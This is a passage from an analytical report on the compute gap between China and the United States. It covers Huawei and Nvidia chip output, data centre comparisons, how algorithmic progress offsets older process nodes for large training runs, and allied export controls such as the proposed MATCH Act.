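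In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that even with the faster schedule, Huawei will stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030 in both chip performance and total output. Epoch AI's longer study puts the gap in chip performance at three to four years.

A year earlier the gap seemed to be closing. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that the best Chinese chip had risen from about a tenth of the performance of the best Western one in 2018 to a third in 2025, measured with 16-bit numbers. But TSMC made many of the dies in that Chinese chip, the 910C. Biren's BR100, a Chinese design from 2022, slightly exceeded the H100 on paper, but Biren could never make it in quantity because export controls cut it off from TSMC. Chinese designers had come close to Nvidia while they could use TSMC's fabs, and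 the gap widened again when they had to rely on SMIC.

### More optimistic estimates

Many forecasts of Chinese success measure how much of its own chip demand China will meet, rather than how far it trails the leader. Morgan Stanley expects China to supply about 70% of its own AI chips by 2030, according to 杨 in *大摩重磅报告：GPU与XPU，谁将胜出？*. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a higher forecast from other analysts. Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, gives a figure of 66% by 2035 for advanced chips of all kinds.

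These are shares of the Chinese market, and they can rise without China making more chips. If China makes one million chips and imports three million, it is 25% self-sufficient. Stopping the imports would make it 100% self-sufficient but leave it with a quarter as many new chips. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

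The Chinese broker BOCOM International makes a bolder forecast about output. Its report, *科技行业：2027年AI增长能见度上升* (王, 2026), assumes that Chinese companies will ship five million of the 34.5 million AI chips shipped worldwide in 2027, or 14%. If a Chinese chip does a fifth as much work as the average foreign one, those chips will provide about 3% of the computing power.

Patel and colleagues thought China could make enough processors for five million 910Cs in 2026. Those chips would equal 3.8 million H100s, or about 17% of Nvidia's output. This shows how much the HBM controls may have achieved, but it is a poor forecast because the memory they needed did not arrive.

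Epoch AI also tested its conclusion with extreme assumptions. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. If Huawei also spent more than $40 billion smuggling in ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese suppliers, it would reach about 11 million. For 2030, Epoch AI assumed that China would process two million wafers of DRAM a month and use 30% of them for HBM.

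| Estimate | Year | Chinese output | Compared with Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, generous case | 2027 | 4 million Huawei chips | 2% |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 2026 | 1.5 million Huawei chips | Under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1% |
| Epoch AI, tenfold smuggling | 2028 | 11 million H100-equivalents | 11% |
| Epoch AI, very rapid growth in memory | 2030 | 12–18 million H100-equivalents | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |
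| Patel and colleagues, unlimited memory | 2026 | Over 5 million 910Cs | About 17% |

The 2030 figure matters most for a forecast over decades. Nvidia will presumably make more in 2030 than in 2028, so Huawei's real share would be below 12–18%. But 12 million H100-equivalents is half of what Nvidia will make in 2026. A follower can stay far behind the leader and still have much more computing power than anyone had a few years earlier.

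### Two data centres compared

Estimates of chip output depend on secret production figures, but outsiders can check them against data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units on the roofs and estimated how much heat the units could remove. Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so they could then estimate how much power each building could supply to its servers. They used signs such as water vapour and moving fans to judge which buildings were running, and Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

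Horinger has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, though the estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, which SpaceX's AI business runs in Tennessee, has about 1.11 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Horinger therefore has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre, and no more than 13% at the top of its range.

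The gap in time is much smaller. The largest AI data centre in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Horinger reached that size in August 2026, so the largest Chinese sites are about two years behind the record, which has doubled every seven months. Huawei can be four years behind in chips but only two in data centres because it can put a large part of its output in one place. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger had taken 11% of all 910Cs sold.

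Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. That would be less than 8% of what Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to have a year earlier. Other Chinese sites may grow faster, and two of them may already be slightly larger than Horinger.

### Why the lag can shrink while the share falls

If a follower repeats the leader's growth exactly *L* years later, and the leader's output multiplies by *G* each year, then

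follower's output / leader's output = 1 / *G*^*L*

| Leader's yearly growth | Follower 4 years behind | Follower 3 years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 35% | 46% |
| 2.1 times | 5% | 11% |
| 3 times | 1% | 4% |

Epoch AI's forecasts for Nvidia imply that its output will grow about 2.1 times a year from 2026 to 2028, so a follower four years behind should make about 5% as much, close to Huawei's estimated share. If Huawei narrowed the gap to three years but Nvidia's growth rose to three times a year, Huawei's output would fall to 4% of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's growth slowed to 1.3 times a year, Huawei's output would reach 35% of Nvidia's even if it stayed four years behind.

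Such a slowdown could come from the market. *AI瓶颈大辩论* (鲍) reports a September 2026 debate between two chip analysts, Ben Bajarin and Jay Goldberg. They agreed that much of the capacity ordered around the start of the year would not begin producing until 2028. Bajarin expects demand to absorb it, while Goldberg expects a glut and a price war, as in earlier chip cycles. If a glut led TSMC and the memory makers to stop expanding, China's state-funded industry would probably keep building, and its share would rise quickly.

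Huawei's choices can also move performance per chip and total computing power in opposite directions. In 2026 it switched from the large 910C to the smaller 950, which is easier to make. Performance per chip fell from about 0.76 H100-equivalents to 0.5, but Huawei nearly doubled the number of chips and its total computing power rose by roughly 60%.

Huawei's earlier roadmap would have done the reverse. Huawei planned to quadruple performance between the 950 and the 970, which was due in 2028, while SMIC's next process increases density by only 20%. The remaining 3.3-fold improvement had to come from better designs or more silicon in each package. If it all came from more silicon, each 970 would use 3.3 times as much wafer area as a 950. Each chip would be four times as powerful, but each wafer would yield only 20% more computing power.

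### What packaging, clusters and cheap power can offset

Packaging is a relative strength for China, whose companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades. According to Epoch AI, export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond two layers of circuits together. Besi, a Dutch company that leads the market for one type of bonding machine, made 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% by the fourth quarter.

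But Nvidia is using the same methods from a better starting point. It is expected to stack processor dies in 2028, while Huawei plans to do so in its AI chips only in 2030. TSMC also plans to more than double the size of its largest packages between 2026 and 2028. Packaging will therefore help Huawei improve but is unlikely to help it catch up before 2030.

Larger clusters can make up for weak chips in some kinds of work. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips so that all can exchange data at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 in the same way, at less than half the speed per chip. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 such systems by September 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Huawei's next system connects 8,192 chips. Data moves fast within a rack of 64 but may have to queue on shared links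 to reach distant racks.

This arrangement suits models made of many small specialised parts, called experts, because each chip can hold a few experts and exchange short messages with the others. It is much less suited to work with heavy traffic between distant chips. Huawei has not published figures on how well the system handles such traffic.

A better network can bring chips closer to their theoretical speed, but not beyond it. If Nvidia's customers get 40% of that speed, then even an impossible 100% for Huawei's customers would be a gain of only 2.5 times, which would raise Huawei's 4% to 10%. In practice, Huawei's software is still a handicap. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia.

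Cheap, abundant electricity also helps China by making less efficient hardware affordable to run. Horinger uses about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that China's boom in power generation could narrow the AI gap. But power does not limit China's AI industry today. At Horinger's rate of about 1.5 kW per chip, Huawei's entire 2026 output would need roughly 2.3 GW, while China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024 alone.

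More power plants can't give Huawei more chips, but they could help China narrow the gap in the 2030s if Chinese chip production grows severalfold and American data centres have to wait years for grid connections. The leader's chips would then stand idle or go elsewhere, and the gap in chips running would be smaller than the gap in chips made.

### What advanced AI could do to the gap

AI can already improve chips and the software that runs on them. AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in 2025, writes programs, tests them and develops the best ones further. It simplified an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming AI chip. It also made one frequently used part of Google's AI software 23% faster, which cut the training time of the company's models by 1%.

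More capable AI systems could especially help a follower. Much of what China lacks is engineering experience, and an AI system that could diagnose a faulty wafer as well as a TSMC veteran would supply some of it without experienced engineers having to move there. But the leader's engineers would have the same help. In Krugman's terms, AI could raise both *i* and *t*. If both doubled in the earlier example, their ratio would stay at 0.8, but the follower would copy the average product after two years instead of four.

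How much AI could shorten the work depends on how much of it AI can speed up. ASML's customers needed 12 years to get from the first EUV test chips to commercial 5 nm chips. If AI made a quarter of that work ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, the 12 years would become 9.3. If it sped up half the work by the same factor, they would become 6.6, and if it sped up nine-tenths, 2.3. Under the same assumptions, a Chinese programme that made its first EUV test chips in 2030 would reach commercial production between 2032 and 2039, instead of in 2042.

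Physical work will probably keep setting the pace. AI can do little to shorten the two or three months that a wafer spends in the fab. Fabs and packaging lines take 24 to 36 months to build and qualify, a figure that both analysts in the September debate accepted. In China in 2026, Huawei had its 960 design ready early, but SMIC was still short of equipment and CXMT was short of working HBM, and better designers would not have removed either shortage.

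A better engineer can make faster progress even when each experiment is slow, because they need fewer experiments. If raising a yield takes 20 rounds of ten weeks each, the work lasts almost four years. An AI system that chose the tests well enough to need only ten rounds would halve that time. Fabs can also test different settings on different wafers in one batch, or run a few steps in isolation and measure the result within days.

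Better software can make existing chips faster without a fab. In tests by SemiAnalysis that Epoch AI cites, the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running AI models and 9,228 with another. That nearly fivefold gain is larger than the difference between most chip generations. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so Huawei probably has more such gains left to find. AI is well suited to finding them because it can test each change within minutes.

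AI will therefore probably speed up software and chip design first, yield improvement next, and the construction of fabs and lithography machines last. This order favours China in the short run, since its software has the most room to improve, but it helps less with machines, where China is furthest behind.

The side with more chips could also pull further ahead, because it can run more AI researchers. Grossman and Helpman found a similar effect in their model, where a larger workforce raises the inventing country's relative wages because the rate of invention responds to the workforce's size. In Krugman's version, a larger workforce lowers those wages, because the rate of invention stays the same and more workers share the same exclusive products. AI researchers would add to the inventing country's workforce, and their number would depend on chips.

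Suppose the leader can run 25 times as many AI researchers, in line with Nvidia's lead over Huawei in 2026. If the speed of research rises with the square root of their number, the leader works five times as fast. The real advantage would be smaller, because China also uses imported and rented Nvidia chips. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make itself in a year until 2028 or 2029.

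Physical bottlenecks would limit this advantage too. If every process change takes ten weeks to test, 25 times as many AI researchers soon run out of results to study. Slow experiments would limit how much AI can help China catch up, but also how much it can help the leader pull ahead. The leader would gain most if design and software could advance quickly while a follower still had to build its machines by hand, which is roughly the situation in 2026. Even then, AI might bring TSMC to the physical limits of silicon years earlier than expected, and *i* would fall to zero unless the leader also found something better than silicon.

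## When older process nodes are good enough for dangerous training

A country that wants to train a particular AI system doesn't need the newest chips if it can make enough older ones. Older chips can do the same arithmetic, but more slowly and with more energy. Better training methods meanwhile reduce the arithmetic needed to train the system.

### Why older chips need more silicon and energy

A chip calculates by switching transistors, and each switch has to charge a transistor's gate and a short length of wire. The energy this takes is roughly

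energy per switch = capacitance × voltage²

where capacitance measures how much charge the gate and wire hold at a given voltage. Smaller transistors and shorter wires hold less charge, and often work at a lower voltage too. If a new node cuts capacitance by 30% and voltage from 0.80 to 0.75 volts, each switch takes 38% less energy.

An older node also fits fewer transistors on a die. Designers can't make up for this with a much bigger die, because the largest AI chips already nearly fill the area that a lithography machine can expose at once. The buyer needs more chips instead.

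Three Nvidia chips with dies of almost the same size, 814 to 826 mm², show the combined effect. Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days, and its chips average 35% of their maximum speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The run then needs chips with a combined maximum of 1.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second.

| Chip | Process | Maximum 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP a second) | Power per chip | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP | Power for the chips alone |
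|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 125 | 300 W | 147,000 | 44 MW |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 312 | 400 W | 59,000 | 24 MW |
| H100 (2022) | 4 nm-class | 989 | 700 W | 19,000 | 13 MW |

TSMC's 12 nm process is a refined version of its 16 nm process and is comparable to SMIC's 14 nm process. A developer limited to that generation needs about eight times as many chips and 3.4 times as much electricity as one with H100s.

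The node explains only part of this difference. The H100 has 3.8 times as many transistors as the V100 but is 7.9 times as fast, so the remaining factor of about two comes from better design and a faster clock. Design made an even bigger difference between the V100 and its predecessor, the P100, which used the closely related 16 nm process and the same 300 W but reached only 21 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia made the V100 six times as fast mainly by adding circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research in which specialised features such as shorter number formats increased computing per dollar by up to ten times.

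A country confined to an old node can still adopt newer chip designs. Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 50% more arithmetic per square millimetre than the A100, although both use 7 nm-class processes. The table therefore overstates what a country would lose by staying at 7 nm or 14 nm in 2026.

### Whether the penalty is affordable

Servers, networks and cooling also use power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, or 1.7 times what the chips use. With the same overhead, the V100s would need 75 MW and the H100s 22 MW. At $80 per megawatt-hour, 180 days of electricity would cost $26 million for the V100s and $8 million for the H100s, a trivial difference for a government.

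Coordinating so many chips is harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 147,000 V100s would stop about every 20 minutes. More chips also have to exchange more data, which lowers their average speed. If they ran at 20% of their maximum speed instead of 35%, the run would need 257,000 V100s.

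Making the chips would take little of China's capacity. A wafer has room for about 63 dies the size of an A100's. Even at a yield of 20%, 59,000 such chips would take about 4,700 wafers, roughly a week's output at 20,000 wafers a month. With five HBM stacks each, they would use 295,000 stacks, or 6% of what CXMT might make in a year.

The largest training runs are now much bigger. The largest with a published estimate is Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would take around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

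Data centres of that capacity exist. In December 2025 the largest could complete more than 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, and Colossus 2 was likely to more than double that by the end of 2026 (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so 40 such runs a month for six months would also total about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

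A run of that size would take 7.3 million V100s drawing 2.2 GW or 2.9 million A100s drawing 1.2 GW, counting only the chips' own power. China could supply the electricity, but the A100s would need 15 million HBM stacks, about three times CXMT's estimated yearly output. All the AI chips that China makes in 2026, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could in theory complete the run together in 180 days. But many of them rely on foreign memory, and no single project will get them all.

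### How researchers measure better training methods

Algorithmic progress is the improvement of training methods, which include the model's design, the choice of training data and the way the model learns from it. Progress of 3× a year means training a given system takes a third as much computing each year as the year before.

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of performance and find the model that reaches it with the least computing each year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best methods matched AlexNet with 44 times less computing, an improvement of about 1.7× a year. But the result depends on the level chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that a harder target makes progress look faster, because old methods might have needed far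 more computing to reach it.

For language models, the standard estimate of 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. Its statistical model assumes that methods improve steadily and that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that the developers who used the most computing probably also had better methods, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing. If so, progress might be several times slower or faster than estimated.

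Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, needed a measure of capability that works for both old and new models, since most tests become too easy within a few years. They combined 38 tests taken by 179 models into a single score, which they describe as

score = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here *k* is the benefit of more computing and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k* comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family use the same methods and differ mainly in size. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. A year of better methods was therefore worth about six times as much computing (exp(0.297 / 0.168)). The result is sensitive to *k*. Using the value from one Llama family gives 4× a year, and using the value from another gives 20×.

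The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works. It uses scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a dozen score levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16× a year on the median line and about 60× a year on a weighted average.

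The lines vary from 2× a year at one level to 30,000× at another. A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Without them, the average was 44× and the median 16×. The critic pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, but still forecast that the computing needed for one high score would fall 13-fold over the following year.

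| Study | What it compares | Yearly reduction in computing |
|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Image classifiers as good as AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Language models, 2012–2023, initial training only | 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Leading models, by combined test score | 6× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each test score, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

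The higher estimates cover more kinds of improvement. The 3× figure leaves out post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason step by step. MIRI's estimate includes post-training and measures how little computing others need to reach a level of capability after someone has reached it first. Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capability with 3% of the computing used to train the larger model. Distillation requires the larger model to exist first, and it does not by itself take the smaller model beyond the larger one.

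Catch-up is the better measure of how soon a country with old chips could reproduce a dangerous system that others have built. The lower estimates are more relevant if the country wants to build one first. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year for all improvements together, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

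These figures assume that progress is equal for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern Transformer, the type of model behind nearly all current chatbots, and undid its improvements one at a time to see how much more computing it needed. Most of the improvements had each cut the computing needed by less than half. An LSTM, the type of model that Transformers replaced, needed 7.9 times as much computing as the modern Transformer with all its improvements.

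They then trained both types at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a stricter level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 29 times as much computing. Extrapolated to the scale of a typical notable model of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, the gains were

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with Transformers
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between the size of the model and the amount of data
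- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

The total is roughly 3,400-fold, or 2.1× a year since 2012. At 10¹⁶ FLOP it might be only 20-fold.

The evidence for this is limited at the relevant scales. The largest experiments used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so their results must be extrapolated across several orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also tested for gains that grow with scale and found almost none, though it used data from published models rather than experiments.

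If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a country with old chips still gets the full benefit of existing methods. A million V100s could complete a run of 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days, which is 50,000 times the scale at which Transformers were already 352 times better. But if most past gains came from applying two ideas at ever larger scale, as their finding suggests, future gains could shrink once everyone uses those ideas, unless someone finds a third.

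Better data may contribute more to progress than better model designs. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a small-scale study from September 2026, compared older and newer model designs and training texts, and found that the texts made more difference. A country can collect and filter text without the newest chips, although the best filters are AI models.

### How long a shortfall lasts

If a country's largest possible run is too small for a given system, better methods close the gap after

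t = ln(needed / available) / ln(yearly gain)

years. A shortfall of a thousandfold closes in 6.3 years at 3× a year, 3 years at 10× and 1.7 years at 60×. At the 2.1× that Gundlach and colleagues found, it takes 9.3 years.

The same formula converts the hardware penalty into a delay. The V100 is 7.9 times slower than the H100, and better methods make up that difference in 1.9 years if they improve 3× a year, 11 months at 10× and six months at 60×. For the A100, the delay is a year at 3×. On these estimates, confining a country to 14 nm instead of 4 nm delays it by at most about two years, if it can make just as many chips.

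The table below combines the two effects for a country that can put a million chips into one 180-day run. CXMT could supply enough memory for about that many chips in a year, at four stacks per V100 and five per A100. The first target is a system that takes 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train with 2026 methods, about as much as that year's largest runs. The second is a hypothetical system that takes 10³⁰ FLOP with the same methods. Nobody knows how much computing a catastrophically dangerous system would need.

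| A million chips like the | Largest run | Years until 5 × 10²⁷ is in reach, at 3× / 10× / 60× | Years until 10³⁰ is in reach, at 3× / 10× / 60× |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (14 nm-class) | 7 × 10²⁶ | 1.8 / 0.9 / 0.5 | 6.6 / 3.2 / 1.8 |
| A100 (7 nm) | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 / 0.5 / 0.3 | 5.8 / 2.8 / 1.6 |
| H100 (4 nm-class) | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 0 / 0 / 0 | 4.8 / 2.3 / 1.3 |

Counting from the end of 2026, a country confined to 14 nm would reach the harder target in mid-2033 if progress is 3× a year, in early 2030 at 10× and in late 2028 at 60×. A country confined to 7 nm would reach it only three to ten months earlier. The rate of progress affects the date far more than the node does, and it is also the most uncertain number in the calculation.

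The number of chips also matters more than the node. With 100,000 chips instead of a million, every date comes 2.1 years later at 3× a year, one year later at 10× and seven months later at 60×. A country that doubled its chip supply every year would gain 6× a year at the lowest rate instead of 3×, and the 14 nm country would then reach the harder target in about four years instead of 6.6. Controls on HBM and fab equipment limit the number of chips, so they can delay a country even if its engineers have mastered the process.

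A country can't escape these limits by training one model for years, because a run mostly uses the methods available when it begins. If the run has to finish by a certain date, the best length is 1/ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which methods improve each year. That is 11 months at 3×, five months at 10× and three months at 60×. Anyone starting earlier would do better to wait for improved methods. The leaders face the same limit. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training computing since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, so growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

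### Better methods help the leader too

Pilz and colleagues identify two effects of cheaper training. More developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can get more from the same budget (the performance effect). Suppose a leader can afford a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and a follower can afford 7 × 10²⁶, and training methods then become ten times as efficient. The follower can now do better than the leader could before, but the leader has also improved and still has about seven times as much computing power.

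Whether the follower has become more dangerous depends on the type of threat. In computer security, the leader could use its better model to find and repair weaknesses before the follower's model can exploit them. Controls that preserve the leader's advantage would then work for as long as that advantage lasts. Biology may be different. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design. Such a capability is dangerous as soon as the follower has it, however far ahead the leader is.

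The leader's advantage also shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra computing has barely improved them since. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, followers eventually catch up with the leader.

The leader still reaches each level of capability first, which gives others time to prepare. A follower with 25 times less computing power, about the gap between Huawei and Nvidia, reaches the same level 2.9 years later if the computing needed falls 3× a year, 1.4 years later if it falls 10×, and 9 months later if it falls 60×. The delay shrinks if the follower's chip supply grows. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this time to test the leading models for dangerous abilities and build defences.

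The two views of danger can call for opposite changes to regulation. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari cites a proposal to raise this threshold to 10²⁶, since the largest runs have grown so much. That makes sense for watching the most capable models, but catching every model with a certain dangerous ability requires lowering the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3× a year, matching the March 2023 version of GPT-4 would take about 3 × 10²³ FLOP at the end of 2026, well below the current threshold. About 500 V100s could do that in 180 days.

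### Whether the gains will continue

Algorithmic progress could slow if researchers need large experiments to find better methods. Developers report that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a method can also look poor in a small test even though it would have worked at scale. They conclude that limits on computing, including chip supply, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

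Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked up the experiments behind 36 improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in initial training. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100s, equivalent to 63 V100s. The inventors of the Transformer used a single machine with eight P100s. A quarter of the improvements needed hardly any training because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, though some of these needed many chips for a short test. Barnett infers that export controls are unlikely to slow rival countries' research into better methods.

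The study counts only published experiments and leaves out failed attempts and the secret work of companies such as OpenAI and Google. Later tests at full scale often cost far more than the original discovery. The two findings are compatible, since the Transformer cost little to invent but showed its full value only in much larger models.

The computing used in experiments is also growing, by about 2.5-fold a year among improvements that needed substantial training runs. If the trends continue to 2028, a typical discovery will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. Those H100s are equivalent to about 7,900 V100s, which a country with a working 14 nm fab could easily make. A chip shortage would hurt the country more by limiting how many ideas its researchers could test at once.

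Secrecy could slow followers more than a lack of chips would. In 2019 OpenAI described how it designed and trained GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost nothing about how it designed and trained GPT-4. If the leaders' best methods stay secret, the computing power a follower needs will fall only as fast as it makes its own discoveries or learns the leaders' methods through leaks. But China has strong researchers of its own. DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 improvements that Barnett traced for DeepSeek-V3, though companies tend to cite their own work, which may inflate that count.

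Governments could also restrict the research itself. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably require this. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly, which is conceivable because few people can advance the most capable models. But researchers could move to countries that refuse inspection, and governments may not open their classified programmes to foreigners. A laboratory that needs only eight H100s, as in the 2025 study, is also much easier to hide than a data centre.

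AI systems that do research would make such restrictions much less effective, and could push progress beyond 60× a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would improve methods 100,000-fold within a year, enough to close every gap in the table above. It says the most likely obstacle is a shortage of computing. A lack of training data could also be an obstacle, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that it would only slow the acceleration.

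### Using a model that someone else has trained

A country that obtains a finished model doesn't need to train one. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but far fewer can run it. Barnett estimates that the largest open models, which anyone can download, are about one terabyte. Forty V100s with 32 gigabytes of memory each could hold such a model, with some room left for its calculations. They could read the whole model about 36 times a second, enough to produce 36 tokens a second for one user even if every token required all of it. The chips would use 12 kW, about as much as a few electric ovens.

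The same is true of a stolen model, since a terabyte fits on a portable drive. Once a model is public or stolen, chip controls can therefore do little to keep its capabilities from a country, but they can still limit how many copies the country runs. One copy may be enough to help design a weapon, but using copies as a large workforce of researchers or hackers would take hundreds of thousands of chips. At that scale old nodes are a serious handicap again, because an H100 reads its memory almost four times as fast as a V100.

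## Keeping the controls in force: allies, retaliation and inspection

How many chips China can make depends partly on the governments of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany. The United States builds no immersion or EUV lithography machines and makes only a small share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It relies on all five governments to keep the companies that make its chips supplied, and four of them matter directly when it wants to deny the same supplies to China.

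| Country | What the United States needs from it | What Washington wants it to withhold from China | How far American law reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | EUV machines for TSMC, Samsung and Intel | EUV and immersion DUV machines, and their servicing | Far, because ASML's light sources come from Cymer in San Diego |
| Japan | Photoresist, wafers, mask blanks | Nikon's immersion machines, Tokyo Electron's best tools | Far for machines, less far for chemicals |
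| South Korea | HBM | HBM | Far, because its memory fabs use American machines |
| Taiwan | Fabrication and packaging | Fabrication of AI chips | Far, for the same reason |
| Germany | Zeiss's mirrors and Trumpf's lasers | The same parts | Mostly through ASML, the main customer |

Two American export rules apply to goods made abroad. One covers goods whose American parts exceed a 25% threshold, which ASML's EUV machine stayed below in 2019. The other, the foreign direct product rule, covers anything made with American software or technology, or in a plant whose main equipment derives from them. Every advanced fab has machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research or KLA, so this rule can apply to almost any advanced chip. The US government used it to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

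A company that defied the rule could be fined, have its assets seized and lose access to American technology, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* But cutting off that technology would also hurt the United States. If Washington stopped Cymer from supplying ASML, ASML could not build the machines that TSMC uses to make Nvidia's chips. The threat is most believable when it concerns a few sales that the ally can afford to lose.

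The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. The United States obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorists' money, and later helped press the company to disconnect Iranian banks.

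To use a hub as leverage, a state needs legal authority over it and officials able to exercise that authority. The United States has the officials but lacks direct authority over some chipmaking hubs, including ASML in the Netherlands, so it uses the direct product rule as a substitute. Farrell and Newman expected targets to respond by building their own networks or finding hubs they could use in return, and China is doing both. Farrell and Newman also warned that allies might start to avoid American-controlled hubs if Washington used them too freely.

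### The MATCH Act

The 2026 dispute over the MATCH Act is the biggest test so far of how far the allies will go. Its terms appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the version that members introduced on 2 April:

- Allies that make chip equipment would have 150 days to match American controls. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.
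- If an ally missed the deadline, Washington would have to claim authority over its machines. Any controlled American content above zero would be enough, and so would a chip inside the machine that someone had presumably made with American technology.
- The controls would cover all immersion DUV machines, however inaccurate, and the tools that make through-silicon vias for HBM.
- Officials would refuse licences for servicing at restricted fabs, including remote software updates and training.
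- Existing fabs in China that foreign companies own, such as Samsung's in Xi'an, would be exempt.
- The law would expire after five years.

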